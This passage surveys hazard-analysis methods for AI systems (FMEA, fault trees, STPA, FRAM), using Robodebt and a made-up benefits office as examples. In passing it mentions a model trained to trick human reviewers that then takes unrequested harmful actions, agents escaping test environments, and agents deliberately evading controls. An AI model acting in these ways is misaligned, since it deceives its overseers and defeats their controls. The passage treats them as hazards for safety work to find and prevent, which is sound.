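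Other researchers replied that some organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In these high-reliability organisations, people treat small anomalies as warnings, check one another's work and value maintenance. A code based on these practices would regulate the organisation as well as its product, and might specify who can halt a launch and how staff report near misses. Robodebt's managers had warnings by the end of 2016, when the public was complaining about inaccurate debts and asking whether averaging was legal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, made improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman's finding.

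Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. A controller can be a thermostat, a caseworker or a ministry. In Dobbe's summary of her theory, a controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process it controls, feedback about the state of that process, and an accurate model of how the process behaves. Robodebt's model of its recipients was wrong because it assumed steady earnings, while the health tool had the wrong goal. A code based on Leveson's theory would require designers to state each hazard, the limit that prevents it, who enforces that limit, and what feedback they use to do so. Leveson also developed STPA, a method for finding such hazards in advance.

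Leveson has an answer to Perrow's worry about extra controls, which Kroll and colleagues adopt. A new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system so that the hazard cannot arise is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity. Her theory fits these cases better than its rivals do, partly because an analyst can describe almost any failure, after an accident, as missing feedback or a wrong model. A harder test is whether people who use the theory find hazards before anyone is hurt.

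### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind older disasters. Their title, *Unsafe at Any AUC*, adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that shifted attention from careless drivers to the design of cars. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however good its AUC is. They group the mistakes into six lessons.

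| Lesson | Disaster behind it | Counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations perceive risk poorly | Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that cold could make the seals of the space shuttle Challenger fail, but the organisations did not act on it | Developers treat benchmark results as proof of safety |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing offered a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence for the 737 MAX-8, where it worked differently | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
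| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion, and later lost her | Companies release test versions that others come to depend on |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened it, and its risk staff changed the model's assumptions | Companies sideline research on harms |
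| Safe components do not make a safe system | Operators at Chernobyl ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended | Developers rely on filters and on models that guard other models |
| Responsibility moves down to operators | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France flight 447 for a crash in which they and the autopilot had interacted badly | Companies put a human "in the loop" and hold that person liable |

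The table simplifies the paper's evidence, which uses some disasters to support more than one lesson. Chernobyl supports three of them, on rush, safe components and operators. This is reasonable for a disaster with many causes, but the six lessons rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to.

The recommendations are mostly about organisations. Kroll and colleagues want developers to employ critics who look for plausible ways a system could fail, but they warn that just appointing one achieves little. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew that the dissent was only a procedure. A useful critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. They also call for records that let investigators trace a system's behaviour back to the decisions behind it, and for workplaces where people can admit mistakes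 without fear. They recommend that developers consult outsiders early, including people who never use a system but are affected by it, and rehearse failures, for example through a premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the possible reasons.

Their most concrete example is the error budget that large internet companies use. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds it, engineers can delay new features. With a target of 99.9% availability, for instance, a service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers commit themselves before they are under pressure to launch.

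But downtime costs the company itself money, whereas wrong debts helped the agency behind Robodebt to meet its targets. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the departments must have understood that the scheme could achieve its projected savings only through automatic averaging. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with an organisation's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for example through regulation. They also concede that researchers have hardly studied whether the documents many AI developers now write about their data and models make anyone safer.

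### Did people know beforehand?

The paper's boldest claim is that the hazards behind such disasters were "well-known beforehand", and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Both of the better-documented cases provide evidence for this. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. The Law Society Journal reports that Australia's Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law.

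It matters exactly who knew what. People can know that spending differs by race without knowing that a particular score is biased, or by how much. Obermeyer and colleagues needed rare access to a commercial tool to show that. The Australian advice went to one department while another, Human Services, was designing the scheme, and there is no evidence that anyone passed it on at the time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the scheme's developers honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the old use of averaging as a last resort. Two policy officials first thought that the law would have to change, but later decided that it would not. The anti-corruption commission considered that the situation "was not as clear as the Royal Commission found".

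The commission was investigating whether six individuals had been corrupt, so it had to concentrate on what each of them believed. It found that two had been, including a Human Services official who intentionally misled the other department in 2015. It also thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in the form it took. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. But the Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and the courts set that settlement aside, as Beach (2026) records in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

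Some of what Kroll and colleagues write also counts against their claim. They say the late shift at Chernobyl did not recognise that the reactor was in a hazardous condition, and that designers usually eliminate the failures they foresee.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and studying only disasters makes this worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects end in disaster. Somebody gave a written warning in 9 of those 10, and also in 594 of the 990 that turned out well. An investigator who looks only at the disasters finds a warning in 90% of them and concludes that people knew of the danger. But of the 603 projects with a warning, only 9 failed, about 1.5%. The warnings were informative, because projects without one failed only about 0.25% of the time, but a manager who stopped every project with a warning would have stopped 594 good ones. Kroll and colleagues have no such comparison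 group. Studies of high-reliability organisations don't supply one either, because they pick organisations with good records and miss careful ones that had accidents anyway.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the organisations could have found these faults with little effort, whether or not anyone already knew of them. The hospital held the diagnoses that showed the score was biased. The Australian government could have tested averaging on past cases in which officers had obtained payslips, and counted the false debts it produced. Neither check depends on a manager picking the right warning out of hundreds, so a code could require both. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended something similar when it asked the departments to document the basis for the assumptions behind such budget measures. For Robodebt, this would have included the assumption that people on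 benefits earn the same amount every fortnight.

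## Can an AI system's failures be listed part by part?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part of a product or step of a process could fail, then ranks the failures to decide which to deal with first. The US armed forces set out the method in a 1949 procedure, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). The car industry's quality standard now requires it for product safety and manufacturing control, as Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. FMEA is similar to the premortem that Kroll and colleagues recommend, but it takes more work because the team has to write an entry for every part, not just record the failures that come to mind.

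### How FMEA works

A benefits office might use a model to compare claims with income records and flag those that look overpaid. A case worker would read each flag and could suspend the payment, and the claimant could appeal.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA in seven steps. A team lists the functions of each part, then the ways each function can go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, it records the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10. It then records the cause and scores how often the failure occurs, and records the existing controls and scores detection, both on the same scale. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Finally, the team recommends actions, starting with the highest numbers, and repeats the exercise as the design changes.

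The detection score is easy to get backwards. Usually, 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues' summary reverses the scale, and a team that multiplied scores from that scale would rank its best-monitored failures as the most dangerous. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids the confusion by calling the score "lack of detectability".

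Two entries for the benefits office might look like this, with made-up scores:

| | Stale income data | Model outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Flag overpaid claims | Flag overpaid claims |
| Failure mode | The model flags a lawful claim | The model flags nothing for a few hours |
| Effect | The claimant loses money for rent and food | Some overpayments continue for another day |
| Cause | The income record predates a job loss | A server restarts |
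| Control | The case worker reads the flag, and the claimant can appeal | Staff notice that the list is empty |
| Severity | 8 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 8 |
| Detection | 6 | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 192 | 192 |

The stale record gets a 6 for detection because the case worker often looks at the same record the model used. The outage gets an 8 because staff could mistake an empty list for a morning with no cases.

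The failures that FMEA identifies depend on how the team words the system's function. If Robodebt's designers had written "calculate average fortnightly income", they would have found nothing wrong, because the program did the sum correctly. Averaging would have counted as a failure mode if the function had been "establish what this person earned in this fortnight". Likewise, the American health score worked if its function was to predict next year's costs, but failed if it was to find the sickest patients. FMEA has no step for choosing between such wordings.

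### The risk priority number

Few people would think that stopping a family's rent money is as urgent as restarting a server. The two failures tie because the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three ranks has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, and nine combinations give 192.

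The bands in *Towards Quality Management* show how far ranks can differ from the quantities they represent. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. Its detection scale runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes unnoticed to more than 1 in 5. If the benefits office spreads these ranges over ten ranks so that each step multiplies the figure by the same amount, outages, with an occurrence score of 8, are about 16 times as frequent as wrongful flags, with a score of 4. Outages are also about 5.4 times as likely to go unnoticed, because their detection score is 8 and that of wrongful flags is 6. Unnoticed outages are therefore about 86 times as common as unnoticed wrongful flags.

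On those figures, the two failures do equal harm overall only if one wrongful flag is 86 times as bad as one outage. The tied score of 192 is based on a ratio of 8 to 3. Nobody at the office chose either ratio, and multiplying the ranks lets the team avoid discussing how much worse one failure is than the other.

A one-point disagreement about severity can also change the numbers by very different amounts. Raising the outage's severity from 3 to 4 increases its number to 256, while raising the wrongful flag's severity from 8 to 9 increases its number to only 216. Such disagreements are likely early on, when a team has little information. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025), which also calls these scores ordinal, reports that they are often preliminary or missing when a factory first analyses a production line.

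The problem is worst for rare disasters. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI model that is rewarded in training for outputs that trick its human reviewers, and goes on to take harmful actions that nobody asked for. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, and expect an extreme score. But if those ratings become 10, 2 and 10, their product is 200, barely more than the score for the server outage.

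The American and German car industry associations answered this objection in a joint 2019 handbook, which replaces the multiplication with an action-priority table. The team looks up its scores for severity, occurrence and detection in the table to find whether a failure has high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The benefits office could write its own version, which would put the stale data first. A failure with a severity of 7 or more would be high priority unless it was both very rare and easy to spot, and one with a severity of 3 or less would never be high priority.

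The main advantage of a table is that somebody has to decide openly what outranks what, and others can dispute the decision. But the scores are still guesses, and putting severity first can mislead in a system that covers a whole population. A mistake that makes each claimant spend an hour on the telephone may deserve a severity score of only 3, but if it happens to 500,000 people it wastes 500,000 hours. An office using the table therefore needs to decide whether severity means harm to one person or to everyone affected.

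### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a loss back to its causes. The analyst writes the loss at the top and, below it, the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives.

For a lawful claimant to go a month without money, the model must flag the claim AND the case worker must suspend payment AND the appeal must fail to restore it in time. The flag may come from stale income data OR from a mix-up between two people with the same name. The appeal may fail because the office sent its letter to an old address OR because the queue is too long. A minimal cut set is a set of events that together cause the loss, but would not if any one of them were removed. This fault tree has four minimal cut sets, each with three events. One consists of stale income data, a case worker who suspends payment, and a letter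 sent to the old address.

Suppose the old income and the old address are in the same record, which nobody updated after the claimant lost a job and moved. That record causes both the wrongful flag and the missed letter, so the loss takes only two events instead of three. In an FMEA, the income and the address would probably be separate entries, each with a modest score. A fault tree gives the analyst a better chance of seeing the connection, but only if someone thinks to ask where the income and address data come from. The tree also covers only the losses that someone thought to put at the top.

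### Versions for AI

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues brought FMEA into AI auditing in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They proposed that companies audit their own AI products before launch, with an FMEA early in the audit to help decide what to test. They illustrated the audit with imaginary projects, so the paper doesn't show what the audit would catch in a real one. According to Rismani and colleagues, Raji's team also warned that companies often assess risks quickly and piecemeal, which makes it hard to see how the risks relate to technical components.

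*Towards Quality Management* applies FMEA to a simplified clinical process that includes a model, and finds that the model fits in smoothly. It groups the causes of a wrong prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. "Improper input" is a broad category. It would include the images from the new scanner in Jordan's ultrasound story, and a team would find that problem only if someone knew that the clinic had changed its machine.

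An ordinary FMEA also does not consider who suffers from a failure. Li and Chignell (2022), in *FMEA-AI*, address this by identifying groups of users and estimating the likelihood and severity of unfair outcomes for them. They define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, which roughly means that people should receive something in proportion to the strength of their claim to it. At the benefits office, stale income data might deserve an occurrence score of 4 across all claimants but 7 among people who change jobs often. The risk priority number for that group would be 8 × 7 × 6 = 336, a higher risk than the average of 192 shows.

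*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) rates hazards on a matrix of impact and likelihood instead of multiplying scores. Experts in bias and in the relevant field discuss how an unfair result could spread through the whole process, including its human steps, until they agree on a rating. The paper's multiple-case study applied the method in organisations, which goes further than an imaginary audit, but the experts could still agree on the wrong hazards. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* is more critical of FMEA, because the method depends on what the experts know and, since it works upwards from the parts, cannot detect complex system-level ethical failures.

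In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics, list failures by the steps of building a model. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and list the failure modes and known remedies for each. For example, if engineers are slow to collect data, the model may learn from the wrong season, so the remedy is to specify the season and weather in the request. Engineers already knew most of these remedies, but tended to apply them only after a model performed badly. The paper provides a method and a partly completed template that other teams can adapt.

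This version suits developers better than it suits the benefits office. Even if developers trained the flagging model perfectly on last year's records, the office could still feed it a stale record today. The case worker and the appeal are also not steps in building a model. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), extends the method and calls it "proven". To justify that word, someone would have to compare projects that used the method with similar ones that didn't, and count the failures each group missed.

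More recent work deals with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and use other software. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA while the system is running to decide which warnings a person should look at. They replace detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Unlike most work on FMEA for AI, theirs includes an experiment with known errors. They ran an agent 220 times on made-up audit documents and planted an error in 100 of those runs. The agent also had known faults, including one that made it read every document as an invoice.

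Boston and colleagues' monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the triage sent only 243 of them to people. Of those, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden files as missing documents. The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from runs without them, because the agent's other faults obscured the difference. The triage used only severity, which the researchers had assigned to each monitor in advance, so in effect it forwarded the output of two of the eight monitors. The invoice fault, which affected every run, generated over 10,000 findings that the triage classed as marginal and left to automatic tracking. The experiment shows that the method can shorten a list, but gives little reason to think that it picks the right findings.

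In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network or organisation around it. Their table of twelve failure modes lists causes, warning signs and controls but no scores. For an agent that takes unsafe actions, one listed cause is excessive permissions, and one control is a separate check that must approve each action. The paper's three case studies illustrate other reliability methods, so the table is untested.

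One entry covers agents that escape from a test environment, which had already happened in several cybersecurity tests when the paper appeared. It is normal for an FMEA to grow from known failures, but this entry also supports a limitation that Younus and colleagues describe, which is that a team without a history of failures has to speculate. Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that would be hard to list under any one part. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed on its own. Leveson's STPA is meant to find hazards like this, which arise from interaction.

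### What practitioners thought

Rismani and colleagues asked people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning what they thought of FMEA and STPA. Between June and August 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies: 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers. The interviewer first asked about current practice, then introduced each method in about five minutes and discussed it for another ten. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the example for STPA was a surgical technique.

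The participants strongly agreed that both methods would add structure to work that was often improvised. They liked the ordered steps of FMEA, and a few said it resembled exercises they already did, but they found that it gave them no systematic way to think about how people and the model interact. Many liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and one researcher thought STPA would help analyse how a model fits into a larger decision. Some worried that a diagram of controllers and feedback would misrepresent society, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it.

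They also found practical difficulties with individual steps. A large model's functions were hard to list because they have no clear boundaries inside it, and a model with no fixed use was even harder to analyse. Some asked whether the company's losses or the public's should count when scoring an effect. Likelihood was also hard to score, and one researcher said that a risk might be 10% or 90% likely and nobody could tell which.

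The larger obstacles were organisational. Product teams earn credit for launches, which risk work can delay. Some companies made ethical review optional, and the people who assessed a component could not always order a change. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire different people and change what they reward.

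These are first impressions, as Rismani and colleagues say. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, and none of them completed an analysis. Rismani and colleagues call such frameworks "necessary but not enough", but a 15-minute discussion of each can't show that they are necessary. The evidence about obstacles is better, because the participants were describing their own jobs.

A smaller study found similar obstacles among people closer to hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight for half an hour each, including the safety lead of an autonomous-vehicle company. They suspect that fear of liability made some people reluctant to talk. Some participants said they struggled to divide an AI system into components, and that they had to start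 again as soon as they finished because the software had changed. Another had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which valued the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. One team left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Teams mostly tracked hazards in spreadsheets.

Martelaro and colleagues also found that formal hazard analysis took place mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, some organisations had avoided looking for hazards because a written record might make them culpable. A design code could change that incentive by making the analysis compulsory, as the car industry's standard does.

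Requiring FMEA has its own risk, though. Younus and colleagues report that companies often treat it as a compliance exercise, even though SAE International's standard, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, says that the result should be better designs, not completed forms. An inspector who sees only the worksheet can't tell whether the design improved. For the stale income data, a code might therefore also require the benefits office to show what it changed, and how many lawful claims the model flagged before and after the change.

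## Can hazards be found by tracing who controls what?

An FMEA worksheet has no obvious row for a loss that happens while every part works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating such losses. An analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, and with what information, then looks for instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Nancy Leveson built the method on her theory that accidents are failures of control, and she and John Thomas published the standard handbook in 2018. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025).

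This section again uses the example of the benefits office, with its flagging model, case workers and appeals. All its details and figures are made up.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses, then the hazards that could lead to them. Two losses will do here:

- L1: Someone entitled to benefits cannot pay for food or rent.
- L2: The public pays benefits to people who are not entitled to them.

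The matching hazards are states of the office:

- H1: The office is withholding money from someone entitled to it.
- H2: The office is paying someone who is not entitled.

A claimant with savings might get through a month of H1, while one without savings might be evicted. The office can't control whether claimants have savings, so the analyst assumes they have none and concentrates on H1, which the office can prevent. Writing down both losses also makes it easier to notice when a target covers only one of them, as Robodebt's budget savings target did by measuring only progress against L2.

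Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that forbids it. For H1, the office must not withhold money from someone entitled to it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add a second constraint for when the first fails. For the benefits office, the second constraint might be that if it does withhold such money, it must notice and pay the claimant before the next rent is due.

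### The control structure

In the diagram, control actions run down from each controller, such as a ministry or a case worker, and feedback runs back up. Analysts use the term "process model" for a controller's beliefs about what it controls.

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry | Benefits office | Sets the rules; sets a savings target | Money saved each quarter |
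| Office managers | Model team and case workers | Set the number of flags; set the time allowed per case | Cases closed and money recovered |
| Model team | Flagging model | Retrains the model; sets its threshold | Which flags led to a suspension |
| Case worker | Payments | Suspends, reduces or restores a payment | The flag and the income record |
| Appeals tribunal | Case worker's decision | Upholds or overturns a suspension | The claimant's evidence |

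The last column already shows two problems. Only the tribunal hears from the claimant, and nobody above the case worker learns what the tribunal decided.

### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. There are four ways this can happen. For the case worker's power to suspend a payment, they might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
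| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The case worker leaves a payment running after the claimant reports a full-time job | H2 |
| Given when it should not be | The case worker suspends a payment because of an income record that predates a job loss | H1 |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The case worker suspends a payment before the office has heard the claimant | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The suspension continues after the claimant has won an appeal | H1 |

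Telling case workers to suspend fewer payments would not solve this, because the first entry would become more common. An FMEA could easily miss the third entry. If a hearing takes six weeks and the rent is due in four, the claimant misses the rent even if the model meets its specification, the case worker follows the procedure and the tribunal reaches the right decision every time.

### Loss scenarios and requirements

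In the last step, the analyst works out why a sensible controller would take the unsafe action. The analyst usually looks for missing feedback, a wrong process model, a bad decision rule, or an instruction that nobody carries out. A case worker might suspend payments early because managers count closed cases, or because the case worker believes someone checked the income record before the flag appeared.

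Another scenario explains why the wrongful flags continue. The tribunal overturns a suspension, the case worker restores the payment, and the office closes the file, but nobody tells the model team. The team's records still show that the flag led to a suspension, so the team counts the flag as correct and retrains the model on it. The model then flags more people like this claimant.

Suppose the office suspends 1,000 payments a month and 300 of the suspensions are wrong. Of those 300 claimants, 100 appeal and 90 win. The model team currently sees an error rate of zero. If the tribunal reported its decisions to the team, the team would see 9%, far below the true 30%, because most of the wrongly suspended claimants never appealed. The office could get a better estimate by checking 200 random suspensions against payslips. It would expect to find about 60 errors, which would put the true rate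 at roughly 24% to 36%.

From these scenarios the analyst might write five requirements:

1. The payment system must reject a suspension unless the claimant has replied, or 28 days have passed since the office confirmed that its letter arrived.
2. The tribunal must send every overturned suspension to the model team within five working days, and the team must correct its records before it retrains the model.
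3. Each month, staff from outside the model team must check 200 random suspensions against payslips.
4. If more than 5% of the checked suspensions are wrong, managers must halt suspensions based on flags until the team has found the cause.
5. The ministry must receive an estimate of wrongful suspensions alongside the savings figure.

These could almost be clauses in a design code, because each assigns a specific duty to someone and an inspector could check whether they carried it out. The analyst can also reduce the harm that mistakes cause. Dobbe lists three principles that Leveson recommends where people share control with software. People should have more than one way to act, be able to act in small steps, and be able to see errors while they are still reversible. For example, a case worker's wrong decision would do much less damage if they could hold back a tenth of a payment while waiting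 for a reply.

### A comparison with FMEA

The practitioners interviewed in 2022 wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) provided some by applying both STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. The study covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that block unwanted content, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product. To learn how people make and use these products, the researchers held workshops with 15 professional artists and interviewed eight experts who worked on developing, evaluating or releasing them. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

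FMEA identified 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, and STPA identified 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Each method found 47 in total, and many overlapped. Both showed, for example, that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups could find the product less useful.

The methods differed in what they revealed about people. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical safeguards might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. At the second stage, STPA also showed that the product team got no feedback from the filter on finished images. Rismani and colleagues note that researchers seldom discuss such problems, partly because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

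This is some evidence for STPA, but the result depends on how the researchers set up the FMEA. They listed the steps of the filtering process, such as removing sensitive records. If they had also listed "receive the requirements" as a step, "the requirements arrive late" would have been an obvious failure mode. STPA has an advantage here because its diagram has to include the handover. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas could carry over from one method to the other. Nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The researchers compared their findings with published work, which could confirm the familiar problems but not the new ones.

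### What STPA needs for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems. A Dutch team was building a simple statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A Canadian project used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to set insulin doses without a person approving each one. The third was a text-to-image product for making storyboards. The analysis of that product seems to draw on the same workshops and interviews as the earlier study.

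The four steps worked for all three, and the third step needed hardly any change. The researchers put their adaptations into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It defines loss more broadly, so for the insulin system a loss can be reduced comfort or autonomy for the patient as well as injury. Analysts using PHASE also draw the system's boundary around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not exactly what the model learns.

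Who is in charge can also change. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning in effect controls them. The same could happen at the benefits office if managers made case workers justify in writing every flag they ignored. The model would then be making most of the decisions, even though the organisation chart still put the case workers in charge.

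PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change after people have designed its safeguards, such as through retraining or wider use. Rismani and colleagues call this class unique to AI, which seems too strong, since Leveson teaches that systems drift towards higher risk. Dobbe traces the idea to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who found that defences tend to decay when organisations are under pressure to cut costs. AI may speed up the change, but the benefits office's safeguards could also become inadequate if it doubled the number of claims per case worker.

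Missing feedback between teams was a common organisational problem in the three cases. People who build a model often use data that another group collected earlier for something else, and have no way to report problems to that group. The sepsis model could also do well when tested by itself even if doctors misread its warnings. The researchers tried the guideline with graduate students and revised it, but the study does not show that it prevented any harm.

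Learned controllers cause a more technical difficulty, because their control actions can be hard to identify. An insulin pump's control action is a dose, but a drone that learned to fly by trial and error turns sensor readings directly into movements and may make no separate decision to "avoid the tree" that an analyst could examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divided a simulated delivery flight into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and tested each under disturbances such as wind and faulty sensors. They acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee. The method also replaces part of the reasoning in STPA with experiments, so an analyst may miss hazards in conditions that nobody simulated.

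### AI companies and missing names

Other researchers have applied STPA to the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Mylius points out that the frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. He used STPA to analyse the scenario in a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside such a company.

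Mylius's analysis identified causes that the sketch had not made explicit, although it was not meant to be exhaustive. Some were organisational. For example, the people responsible for stopping a deployment might lack the authority to do so if research managers objected. Mylius recommends that companies say in their frameworks how they look for hazards. He also suggests a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing analysis and record the cost.

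Carlucci and colleagues examined the frameworks. They combined public documents into a description of a generic AI company, then checked it using a method related to STPA and designed to find controllers, responsibilities and feedback missing from early plans. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents cover day-to-day monitoring in much more detail than who makes and revises the policies behind it.

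The documents do not say who should carry out four control actions: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. They name someone who can expand a deployment but no one who can shrink it. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that these roles are unfilled in practice, since companies may have appointed people without saying so. But outsiders cannot check a duty when no one is named to perform it, and the risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to existing legal duties.

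This is perhaps the most useful result in the work on AI companies, because the problem is easy to find and correct. An inspector can read a framework and underline every action that has no name beside it. A code could require companies to fill in the missing names.

### When nothing goes wrong

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed. An STPA analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe, while a FRAM analyst assumes that everyone is working normally and asks whether ordinary variations could combine to cause an accident.

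The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it, and how much time it has. The output of one function may be an input to another or regulate it, and variation spreads through these connections.

Suppose a claimant at the benefits office has 28 days to answer a letter. Printing it usually takes 3 days, delivery 4, getting payslips from a former employer 10, and scanning the reply 5, for a total of 22 days. The office accepts up to 5, 6, 14 and 7 days for these steps. If each takes that long, the total is 32 days and the claimant loses the payment, even though every step met its target. This may be rare in March but common in December, when the same cause slows the printers, the post and the employer.

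FRAM's main governance finding for AI companies was that several safeguards could weaken together. The people who set the rules might make many small adjustments, each sensible at the time, that all favor faster work. A description of the safeguards would look the same before and after. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report regularly on how well their controls are working, publishing summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor who keeps them confidential.

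FRAM depends on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. It also assumes that technology varies little and that everybody is trying to do a good job. They had to drop the first assumption for AI agents, and the second would fail if an agent were deliberately evading its controls. They also reported discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it was only ordinary software quality management.

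### How much to trust an analysis

Two competent analysts can get different results from the same system if they disagree about which losses count, where the system ends or who controls whom. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which still rely on these judgements but are meant to open them to checking. That answer is reasonable for a research paper but less satisfactory for a code, because an inspector would need to know whether an analysis was good enough. Rismani and colleagues say the field still needs standards for this.

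STPA is thorough only about what is in the diagram. The table for the benefits office has eleven control actions, with four questions for each, so an analyst can show that all 44 were answered. But the table leaves out the private debt collector that the office might hire, so none of the questions cover debt collection, and the 44 answers would not reveal the omission.

Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different analysts list the unsafe actions and comparing their lists. The overlap could also give a rough estimate of how many they missed. Suppose one team finds 40 unsafe actions, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40, so it may have found half of all the unsafe actions, which would make the total 60. Together the teams found 50, so about ten would remain that neither noticed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar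 way. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same actions, as they probably would if neither had ever met a claimant.

STPA also gives no probabilities. This avoids the false precision of multiplying ranks in an FMEA, but an office with 60 requirements and enough money for 20 still has to choose which to fund. Mylius suggests tracing each unsafe action back to its losses and starting with the worst. That helps only a little when most of the actions lead to the same loss. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because they lack data on how often things happen, and they leave the ranking to someone inside a company.

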